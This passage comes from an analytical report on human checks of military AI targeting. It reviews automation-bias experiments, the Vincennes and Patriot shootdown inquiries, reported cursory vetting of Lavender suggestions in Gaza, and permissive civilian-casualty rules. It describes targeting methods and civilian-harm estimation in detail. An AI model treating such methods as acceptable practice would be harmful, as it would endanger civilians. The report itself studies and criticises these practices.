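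Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants in the experiment were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when the expected harm to civilians was high. He reports no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but also calls the work a single study with clear limitations. Neither the abstract nor his essay gives the size of the gap, which could be a few percentage points or several dozen. How reassuring the result is depends heavily on that size.

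The comparison also doesn't show whether participants approved too many strikes. Suppose people approve 90 out of 100 strikes when officers recommend them, and 80 of the same 100 when software does. This would count as aversion to the software, but if 40 of the 100 recommendations are wrong, people still trust the software too much, because they approve at least 20 wrong strikes.

Preferring officers to software is also not always an error. If the software is less reliable than the officers, or nobody has shown that it is as reliable, a cautious person should demand more from it before approving a strike that may kill a family. This caution is algorithm aversion only if the software is at least as good as the officers, and somebody would have to establish that for each targeting system.

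According to Shereshevsky, more detailed information eliminated the gap between software and officers. According to the more cautious abstract, explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. If the gap closed because people approved more of the software's suggestions, this was an improvement only to the extent that those suggestions deserved approval. Whether explanations help people reject the wrong suggestions is a separate question that matters for the design of a human check.

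### Why do the results differ?

The experiments differed in what participants could consult and in what the researchers measured:

| Experiment | Participants | What they could consult | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | A picture, seen briefly and partly hidden | They changed 23% of answers after advice, right or wrong |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | The same, in rounds where the picture was clear enough | Cadets followed about 8% of wrong advice, civilians about 18% |
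| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 and 423 people | Their memory | They reversed 58% and 67% of identifications when a robot disagreed |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Video of the target | Labels had no detectable effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Information supplied with the recommendation | They approved fewer strikes when software supplied the information |

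The chance to check the machine's answer explains the largest difference, which is between the people who relied on memory and the trainee officers who watched a video. The aircraft experiment shows a smaller effect of the same kind, as participants were about three percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds. This explanation has limits, because participants in the flight-simulator study could have checked the instruments and often did not. Reading several instruments takes effort, whereas the trainee officers had to watch the video anyway. An analyst who has to open another program to find the original picture is probably more like the people in the flight simulator.

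In the first robot experiment, participants who reversed their answers had also been less confident at the start, averaging 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Giving way when unsure is sensible if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. It may partly have been, because participants were more likely to reverse a first answer that was wrong. But they also reversed enough right answers to make their overall accuracy much worse.

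This is a problem for armies that want software to extend what their analysts can do. Software is most useful when radar images are faint, terrain is unfamiliar, or there is more data than anyone could read. In those same cases, analysts have the least basis for confidence and the most trouble telling good advice from bad.

High stakes seem to make people more careful, but not reliably. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to trust the software when many civilians might die. In the robot experiments, people were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than an identification of enemies. The researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children. Yet when the robot disagreed, they reversed most of their identifications, so they followed bad advice despite a strong wish to avoid killing the wrong people. They may have followed the robot because they wanted to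 get the answer right.

The experiments provide less evidence about time pressure. In the aircraft task, people had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft, and in the Australian task the stranger was moving. The images in the robot experiments flashed by, but once the target image had reappeared, participants could think for as long as they liked. The extra time did not help them much because they had nothing left to examine. Giving military analysts an extra minute for each target may not help much either if the screen shows only a score. Time pressure could increase or reduce deference, since a hurried analyst may accept a suggestion without checking it, while a hurried gunner may not read the label at all.

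The machine's usual accuracy may matter most for real systems, but these military experiments did not vary it. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reports that people make more automation bias errors with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This makes sense, because each correct answer gives the user a reason to check the next one less carefully. The computer in the flight simulator was usually right, and people stopped checking it, whereas the aircraft adviser was wrong about half the time and the robot's advice was random.

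Using such poor advisers is practical because researchers need mistakes to study. If a tool is right 95 times out of 100, a participant who sees ten recommendations has a 60 per cent chance of never seeing a wrong one (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A study of how people handle its mistakes would need many more trials or participants. It would also need to last longer than a 12-minute survey to give trust time to build.

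Finally, some of the disagreement is about words. Changing an answer after advice, approving fewer strikes when software recommends them, and shooting no more accurately with labels are different outcomes, and one person could show all three. An analyst might trust software less than a colleague and ignore its labels on a clear video, but still follow it when a radar image is too faint to interpret. It is therefore more useful to ask which tasks and working conditions produce automation bias than to ask whether soldiers have it, as though it were a fixed trait.

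### What the experiments leave out

An analyst who reviews 80 suggestions a shift, five shifts a week, from a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time would receive an average of 20 wrong suggestions a week out of 400. An analyst who approved everything would be right 380 times, finish early and perhaps never hear about the 20 mistakes. After two months, this experience would seem to justify not checking. None of the experiments lasted long enough for participants to build up comparable experience.

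The experiments also did not reproduce pressure from superiors. A participant who rejects a recommendation loses nothing, but an analyst who rejects many may have to explain to a commander why the target list is short. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could instruct soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The soldiers would then follow bad advice even if they had no bias themselves, and an experiment on individuals would not detect the problem. The researchers suggest experiments on teams.

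In the aircraft and robot experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas targeting software usually shows its suggestion first. Answering first lets researchers measure who changes their mind, but it also makes people examine the evidence and commit to a judgement. An analyst who sees the suggestion first may have no independent judgement to defend, so the experiments may underestimate how much people rely on such software.

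For the same reason, the aircraft experiments could not measure errors of omission, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. In rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on. The robot experiments also presented every target and never asked participants to find one the machine had missed. A realistic test would have people search a large area with software that flags most targets, and would count how many of the unflagged ones they find. It could also include unflagged civilians near a target, like the minibus behind the truck.

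The participants are a further limitation. Cadets and trainee officers are young, and many will never review target lists in their jobs. Kahn and colleagues recommend similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers, who may know the work better but have less training in AI. The Israeli experiments are the most relevant to targeting because they used military personnel and a replica of a real system, but their participants also knew that nobody would die.

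Unlike participants in experiments, the crew of the USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot crews of 2003 made their decisions in combat. The weakness of these real cases is that investigators had to work out afterwards what the crews had believed about their machines.

None of these experiments tested drone navigation. The machine advised participants on what something was or whether to strike it, never on where it was. None of them measured how many people would notice that a precise mark on a map was 200 metres off, or that a drone's reported position had slowly drifted under spoofing. The flight-simulator study suggests that many would miss such an error if no alarm sounded, even if they had a camera picture that contradicted the map.

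## What did inquiries find when crews misjudged automated air-defence systems?

In July 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner that the ship's computers were tracking correctly. In March 2003 the crew of an American missile battery shot down a British jet that their system had labelled as an incoming missile. The official inquiries only partly support the contrast that writers on automation often draw, in which the first crew ignored its machine and the second trusted its machine too much. The inquiries also established much of what the equipment showed and what the crews did, which outsiders can rarely find out about recent strikes.

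### The USS Vincennes

The USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that uses radar and computers to track aircraft and guide missiles. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the plane and killed all 290 people on board.

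Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar tracks and many of the buttons operators pressed. The table compares the tapes with events in the control room, some of which the team could time only roughly. A nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres.

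| Time (GMT) | Distance and altitude recorded by Aegis | Events in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles, 900 feet | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 nautical miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 nautical miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
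| 06:52 | 22 nautical miles, 9,200 feet | Warnings continue; at 20 miles the captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 nautical miles, 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, an operator starts reporting a descent |
| 06:54 | 12 nautical miles, 12,370 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 nautical miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The F-14 report began with a real signal. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer radio queries with a code, and a separate readout on the ship displayed a code that Iranian F-14s used. But the device did not follow the airliner automatically, and the operator left it querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The main Aegis record contained only the airliner's own code.

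The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The captain received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer began calling out that it was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have read out the distance, which was falling, and others might have taken it for the altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had already decided the aircraft was a fighter and unconsciously made the data fit. Another operator remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through about half a minute after the missile hit it.

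### Did the crew reject correct data?

The case has become a standard example of people overruling a machine that was right. In their paper on the West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. They cite *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), an earlier study of military and civilian accidents, which also says that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian.

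The inquiry does not support the claim about identification. Aegis recorded the aircraft's position, speed, altitude and transponder code, but the radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The code was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one, since military aircraft could send the same type of code. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

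People assigned the aircraft's labels. Standing orders required the crew to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown, assumed enemy", and an operator later tagged this one as an F-14 on the large shared display. The display then presented the operator's mistaken label in the same way as the radar data.

Most of the crew never consulted the correct data, so "rejected" is also too strong a word for what they did. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats, and his large display could not show altitude in real time. He relied on an officer who advised him about air threats. That officer could have seen the climb on his own console, but he listened to his colleagues instead. The officer told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

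Three other people on watch believed the aircraft was descending, though Crowe noted that they might not have reached this view independently. The crew also discounted an officer who jumped up and said, correctly, that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members remembered judging it to be a civilian flight and telling an officer, but that officer did not remember hearing this.

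Fogarty attributed the errors mainly to stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data. None of these is algorithm aversion. The mistake about the F-14 is closer to automation bias, since an operator accepted a code on a screen without establishing which aircraft had sent it. But Fogarty also concluded that the captain might not have fired at the airliner if he had relied only on the system's data.

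The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield and had not answered any warnings. The captain had already asked permission to fire while the altitude reports were still correct, which gives Crowe's view some support. But he then held off and fired only after hearing the false report of a descent, so Crist's view is at least as plausible. The tapes can't resolve the disagreement because they did not record what the captain and his adviser did at their own consoles.

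Investigators corrected the first official account of the Iran Airbus crash. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had originally said the plane was diving and outside its usual air corridor, but it was climbing inside the corridor. Fogarty found no negligence, but this finding deserves less confidence than the inquiry's timeline because the armed forces were judging their own officers.

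### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

Late on 22 March 2003, GMT, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a Royal Air Force Tornado approached on its way back to base. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen.

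Caplin (2004), the defence minister who reported the British inquiry's findings to Parliament, listed several causes: the failure of the Tornado's transponder, Patriot's overly wide criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, and rules of engagement that did not adequately protect friendly aircraft. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons that Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's crew probably did not know about the transponder fault. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure, and that the equipment seemed to the crew to be working normally.

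US Central Command also found that the battery's crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. It attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British explanation is more complete, because the transponder's failure removed a chance to catch the mistake but doesn't explain why the computer classified a jet as a missile.

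The battery was in "autonomous mode", meaning that it was operating on its own, because parts of its communications equipment were still in transit to the Gulf, FlightGlobal reports. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, so the phrase does not mean that the machine decided to fire.

Early the next month, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). Patriot had again misclassified a friendly aircraft. Much less is public about what this battery's crew saw. *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 study from the American defence think tank CNAS, attributes both losses to a mix of human and machine failures.

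Patriot also faced a severe base-rate problem. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the war but only nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in that month, which is a high number relative to nine attacks, even though it is only about one per 20,000 sorties. The rate per sortie would be higher if one counted only the flights that came within range of a battery.

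The Defense Science Board's 2005 review, as summarised by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, found fault with Patriot's displays, software and operating rules. The same study quotes a description of operators who had learned to react quickly and to trust "the system without question". In some incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified aircraft, so human approval was not an effective check.

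The Tornado's crew might have survived if the battery's operators had doubted the symbol that marked the aircraft as a threat. But the transponder query, their only independent check, seemed to confirm the threat, and they lacked the communications equipment that might have told them about friendly aircraft. The volunteers in the flight simulator, by contrast, had correct instruments in front of them. Much of the operators' excessive trust was built into the rules the Army had given them.

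### How the Army and the Navy used similar machines

Aegis has manual and automatic modes much like Patriot's, and both systems can label an aircraft from its speed, course and transponder reply. Kahn and colleagues argue in the 2024 study that the Army and the Navy nevertheless taught people to treat the two systems very differently.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, on the grounds that a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave operators another reason to trust it.

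The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each aircraft, and they could do this manually even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for querying transponders might be faulty. But it also said that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", so distrust of the equipment did not necessarily make a crew slower to fire.

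This comparison is good evidence that an organisation can change how people use a machine without changing the machine, but weaker evidence about which approach is safer. The accidents happened 15 years apart, the crews faced different threats, and each service also used its system successfully for decades. The Navy's extra people gave little protection on the Vincennes, where they mostly repeated one another.

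### What the cases have in common

Both crews had very little time. The captain of the Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

The displays also made doubtful information look certain. On the Vincennes, the code readout did not make clear that a signal might have come from another aircraft. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and the old number later appeared on a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, which an operator briefly selected. The US Department of Defense inquiry ruled out a mix-up because 4131 had never referred to two aircraft, but that reasoning is incomplete because 4474 had. In Kuwait, the crew could not tell from the symbol for an anti-radiation missile how loosely an aircraft could fit the criteria and still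 receive that label.

Training had not prepared crews well for these faults. Fogarty recommended that the Navy review how it taught operators to use the code readout, and that crews practise in exercises that included simulated airliners. According to Crist, the officer coordinating air defence on the Vincennes had qualified only through on-the-job training. Just before the launch, he pressed the wrong button five times while the system kept prompting him to select a weapon. The Patriot crew in Kuwait were newly trained, and the British inquiry named training among the main factors in the loss of the Tornado.

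Some writers put more of the blame on the people who buy and build the systems. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both cases to flaws in acquisition and software development. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which argues for certifying military AI before the Pentagon buys it, says the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The missing altitude display and the wide missile criteria support this view. But the Army and the Navy gave crews quite different instructions for similar equipment, so a good deal about oversight is still undecided after the purchase.

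### How far does the lesson carry?

Aegis and Patriot applied rules that people had written. The British board could therefore examine the criteria that led Patriot to classify a Tornado as a missile, and it found them too broad. A model trained on labelled images has no equivalent rule that an investigator could read or an engineer could narrow. Its errors are harder to predict, so a crew's training is less likely to cover them.

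The crews were also under more pressure to act than analysts usually are. Both crews believed that something was about to attack them and that they could die if they waited. Current analysis tools mostly propose attacks on people, vehicles and buildings that pose no immediate threat to the analyst. Waiting may let a target escape, or occasionally let a missile launcher fire, but there is often time to look again. If an analyst has only a minute for each suggestion, the reason may be the number of suggestions and the pace the command has set. The accidents are therefore more useful for understanding what happens when people lack time to check than for judging how much time a check needs.

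Finally, errors in air defence tend to come to light quickly. American commanders learned the same day that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai. An analyst who approves a strike on the wrong house, however, may never learn of the mistake.

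## How closely were machine-suggested targets checked in Gaza?

Early in the Gaza war, some Israeli intelligence units spent hours checking a target that software had suggested, while others confirmed little more than that the person was a man. This account comes mostly from officers who spoke anonymously to several news organisations. The Israeli military says its directives required an independent check of every target. Both accounts could be partly true, since units can ignore directives, but some officers say the army itself told them a full check was unnecessary.

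The war began after Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and abducting about 250. The Israeli air force had a "target bank", a database of militants and places that analysts had already researched. It used up much of this list within days, according to a New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). Five officers said that many of their colleagues were then encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. By mid-December, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to a report for the American broadcaster NPR, *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023).

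### Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other sites as targets. A Washington Post investigation from December 2024 describes it as machine-learning software that combines the results of hundreds of algorithms. Soldiers use it to search a shared store of intelligence, and it returns the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. An analyst is supposed to vet each suggestion before a senior officer adds it to the target bank. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the system produced 100 a day.

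Lavender suggests people as targets. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, first revealed the software and reports that it gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Developers trained it on data about known members, and it looks for people who resemble them. The Post's sources also describe a score, which they say could rise if someone was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed address and phone number. The second clue must have become much less useful once the bombing began, when many civilians were moving house and losing their phones.

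"Where's Daddy?" tracks people already on a list and alerts a targeting officer when one of them seems to be at home. The name comes from +972 Magazine's sources, but Kingsley describes a similar method. In Kingsley's account, software compared a phone's location with its owner's address and, when they roughly matched, flagged and recorded the owner's calls. Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to the calls to check whether they had found the right man.

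### What the officers alleged

+972 Magazine based its report on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and used such systems. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) appeared at the same time and used the same six accounts, so it doesn't confirm them independently. +972's reporter, Yuval Abraham, said in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *+972 and Local Call* that his sources are either whistleblowers or people who speak openly because they think everything Israel does in the war is justified. At least one of the six defended the use of Lavender. He said a senior commander was worth an officer's time but a junior militant was not, and that he accepted the resulting mistakes.

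According to the officers, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was male, usually by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

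This check could catch some mistakes. If ten of every hundred people Lavender listed were errors and half of those ten were women, removing the women would cut the error rate from 10 to about 5 per cent. But the officers said the common mistakes involved men. Lavender confused militants with police officers, rescue workers, relatives and people with the same name. B. said the most frequent error occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, who would also have a male voice.

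The 20 seconds covered only this step of the approval process. B. said that permission to bomb still depended on an estimate of the harm to civilians. The number of targets alone doesn't seem to have forced him to be so quick. Sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, so unless he had many other duties, he would have had most of a shift left for a closer look. He said that the checks were more thorough at first and became shorter once the software seemed to be right most of the time.

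The best-known figure is 37,000, which four of the officers said was the most people Lavender listed at any one time. It is not the number of people Israel attacked. Applying the 10 per cent error rate would give 3,700 people wrongly listed, but that rate may not apply to a list of this size. The Guardian reports pre-war estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members for Hamas's military wing. If 90 per cent of the list had been right, it would have contained 33,300 real members, more than the highest estimate. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference. But B. said the list grew when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and then included police and rescue workers.

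B. said that officers attacked people with lower scores on days without enough targets. Lowering the threshold usually increases the share of false positives, so the test result would no longer have applied. The sample check also tested for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed many civilians. One person who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of "operatives" included such employees, which would have trained the software to flag similar people. Someone checking the sample with an equally loose definition would have counted those people as correct.

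The officers also disagree about how long this lasted. One, whom the magazine calls E., said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. But the army supposedly approved the lists about two weeks in, and another officer said the tracking expanded to everyone on them a few weeks into the war. Either E. was describing a different unit, or some of the dates are wrong. The alleged use of unchecked lists would have led to far fewer strikes if it lasted a few days rather than several weeks.

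### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has published its full reply to the Guardian, in which it rejects most of this. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants whom the army may attack. It says its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful, and officers to weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians. It also denies having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

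Part of the dispute is about whether to call Lavender a database. Kingsley found 16 soldiers and officials who described databases, including Lavender, that listed suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. A program may calculate scores and store them in a database, and an officer who sees only a list of names would reasonably call the whole system a database. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary that tries to reconcile the two accounts, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

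The IDF's reply also says that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one, which is harder to reconcile with the evidence. Three people familiar with the systems told the Post that Lavender does this. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that found "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and chose a threshold. He didn't name Lavender, and he stressed that people made the final decisions, but his description is very close to the officers' account.

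Directives may have required independent checks, as claimed, but that would not show what happened in a particular operations room in October 2023, which is what the officers were describing.

### What later investigations found

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people and reviewed documents, and its account is more varied than +972 Magazine's. Around 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the "target factory" early in the war, and many of the analysts had to vet suggestions from the Gospel and Lavender, which could take from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction by Lavender. Two people said the army reduced this to one at the outset of the war.

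An intelligence officer said poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division had attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which matches B.'s account. He found it acceptable to halve the work in wartime, but said "they sometimes cut all the work".

An analyst could open a prediction and see the information behind it, but reports to senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A former senior official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports always knew. An internal audit had found that some of the software for processing Arabic failed to understand important slang, and commanders could not have known from the reports which findings depended on that software.

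Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. At least eight officers said some units checked targets more than others. Some units confirmed that a man was a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military said that this was not its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

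| Source | Basis | How people checked Lavender's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| +972 Magazine | Six intelligence officers | Only whether the target was male, which took one officer about 20 seconds |
| The Washington Post | More than a dozen people, and documents | Usually three minutes to five hours; at times only the target's sex, or nothing |
| Kingsley | More than 100 soldiers and officials, and military records | Different in each unit; in some, a listing was enough |
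| IDF | Official statement | Analysts had to examine every target independently |

The three investigations may share some sources, since fairly few people worked with Lavender and nearly all the sources were anonymous. Even so, the later two had many more sources than the first, and both found people who described almost no checking. This very likely happened in some units, but the evidence that it was normal throughout the army is much weaker.

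In a footnote to their paper on the West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues write that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". They argue that the use of Lavender instead reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. They say the controversy is beyond the scope of their paper, and in the footnote they cite only the Post's investigation.

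That investigation supports them only in part. A range of three minutes to five hours contradicts the idea that every review took 20 seconds. But the same article reports that some soldiers checked only the target's sex and others checked nothing, so it can't show that the original claim was wrong about the units the six officers described.

Their second point is stronger. If commanders decided that 90 per cent was accurate enough and told analysts to treat the list as an order, an analyst who approved a name in 20 seconds was obeying instructions, not necessarily showing automation bias. Training analysts to be more sceptical would then have changed little. This explanation also fits the experiment in which Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes when the information came from software, because those participants were free to refuse. However, the commanders' confidence in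 the list and the cursory checks are not competing explanations, because commanders made cursory checking official when they accepted the error rate.

### Software errors, thin checks and permissive rules

At least three things could have led to a civilian's death in Gaza: software that listed the wrong man, an analyst who didn't catch the mistake, or a rule that allowed officers to bomb the right man's home with his family inside. Critics often treat these as a single failure by "the AI".

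The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, shows the third cause almost in isolation. Before Israel attacked his home in 2014, officers phoned two neighbours, and the air force then dropped a small warning projectile on the roof. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, the air force bombed a house where he was visiting relatives, without a warning. The strike killed him and 20 members of his family, including a two-month-old baby, according to Kingsley. The military confirmed that it had targeted a member of Islamic Jihad, so mistaken identity does not explain the relatives' deaths. The attack also came before the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists for general use.

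After reviewing military records, Kingsley reports that an order of 7 October allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even to kill the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars, officers often had to conclude that no civilian would be hurt, and they could rarely risk ten or more. The order also made warning shots optional. Two of the six officers had given +972 Magazine similar limits for a junior militant, one saying 15 and the other 20, though B. said the number fell to five for a time and then rose again. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed but said they remained lawful.

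An invented example shows how much these limits matter. Suppose an air force bombs 100 homes, each containing one listed man and ten civilians, and everyone inside dies. If the list is 90 per cent accurate, ten of the listed men are also civilians, and the strikes kill 1,010 civilians in all. A perfect check of identity would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 110 civilians. The other 900 civilians would still die, because the rules allow ten civilian deaths for each militant. A limit of five would prevent all 100 strikes if officers knew how many people were in each home.

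The causes also affect one another. Even under permissive rules, a force with few names soon runs out of targets. Lavender's lists prevented that, and faster software can increase the total destruction even if every strike is lawful. One officer told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The software made this easy, but the decision was his, and the system his superiors had set up allowed him to make it.

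To work out how many civilians were in a building, the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents had left each one. Officers then assumed that every building in a sector had emptied at the same rate. If half the neighbourhood had left, they counted five people in a building that used to house ten, as Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* explains. A soldier told the Post that, in one campaign against about 50 buildings, the program showed a green light when estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less.

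The method fails when phones have no power, and it misses children who don't own one. It also ignores that families tend to shelter together. For example, a building with 40 pre-war residents in a sector that is three-quarters empty would get an estimate of ten people, even if 60 had taken refuge there. Because ten is under the limit of 20, an officer could follow the rule exactly and still approve a strike that it was meant to forbid.

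Surveillance of the building could have corrected the estimate. Some officers traced the phones of individual residents, which could take more than an hour, but seven officials and soldiers said they often lacked the time or resources for such methods. Checks on a target's location also went out of date. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last established where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

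### Which records could settle the dispute?

To measure the software's errors, investigators would need each person's score on the day officers approved him as a target, the threshold in force that day, and the results of the original sample, including how the checkers defined "affiliated". They would then have to establish independently who the dead were.

Cursory checking would leave different traces. Investigators might learn from computer logs how long an analyst kept a file open, whether they looked at the intercepts it was based on, and how often each unit rejected a suggestion, though they would also have to re-examine a sample of the approved names. Comparing strict and lax units during the same weeks would be especially useful because both worked under the same limits on civilian deaths. If the lax units killed many more people who had no link to an armed group, cursory checking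 was an important cause. If both killed similar numbers of bystanders around correctly identified men, the limits probably mattered more.

Outsiders know most about the orders, because the Times obtained some of them. Most of the rest is not public. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military gives full access to its systems. According to the Post, describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, which helps to explain why sources are anonymous. South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice raises the question of whether software made crucial bombing decisions. Answering that question would require evidence such as military orders and access to the systems.

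AP (2025) reviewed internal company information showing that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI rose in March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level before the week of the Hamas attack. By July 2024 the military was storing more than 13.6 petabytes of data on Microsoft's servers. This is good evidence of heavy use, but it doesn't show what officers did with the results. The March peak also came months after the period when B. says he approved names in seconds.

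Some of the most important records, counts of the civilians killed in strikes, may never have existed. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets told the Times that the military rarely tried to count these deaths, even when it reviewed a strike. Without a count, neither the military nor outsiders with full access to its files could tell whether its estimates of civilian deaths had been right.

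## What is known of American strikes prepared with AI?

American officials have confirmed that they use AI to help find and process targets, but they rarely disclose which strikes involved it. Where strikes have harmed civilians, outsiders have mostly had to infer the software's part from a journalist's book, an official's interview or the timing of events. The evidence differs a good deal between the four main cases:

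| Place and date | Evidence that AI was involved | What people are known to have checked | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, from December 2017 | Maven was at an American base; no public record links it to particular strikes | Unknown for most strikes | At least 79 civilian deaths in two years |
| Barisha, Syria, October 2019 | One journalist's account of a detection | Troops watched a van for about a minute | Two deaths and one maimed survivor |
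| Iraq, February 2024 | An official's general statement about that night's strikes | Unknown | One civilian death that the military has acknowledged |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Official confirmation for the campaign, but not for the strike on a school in Minab | Officials say people made every final decision | At least 168 deaths at the school |

### Somalia, from December 2017

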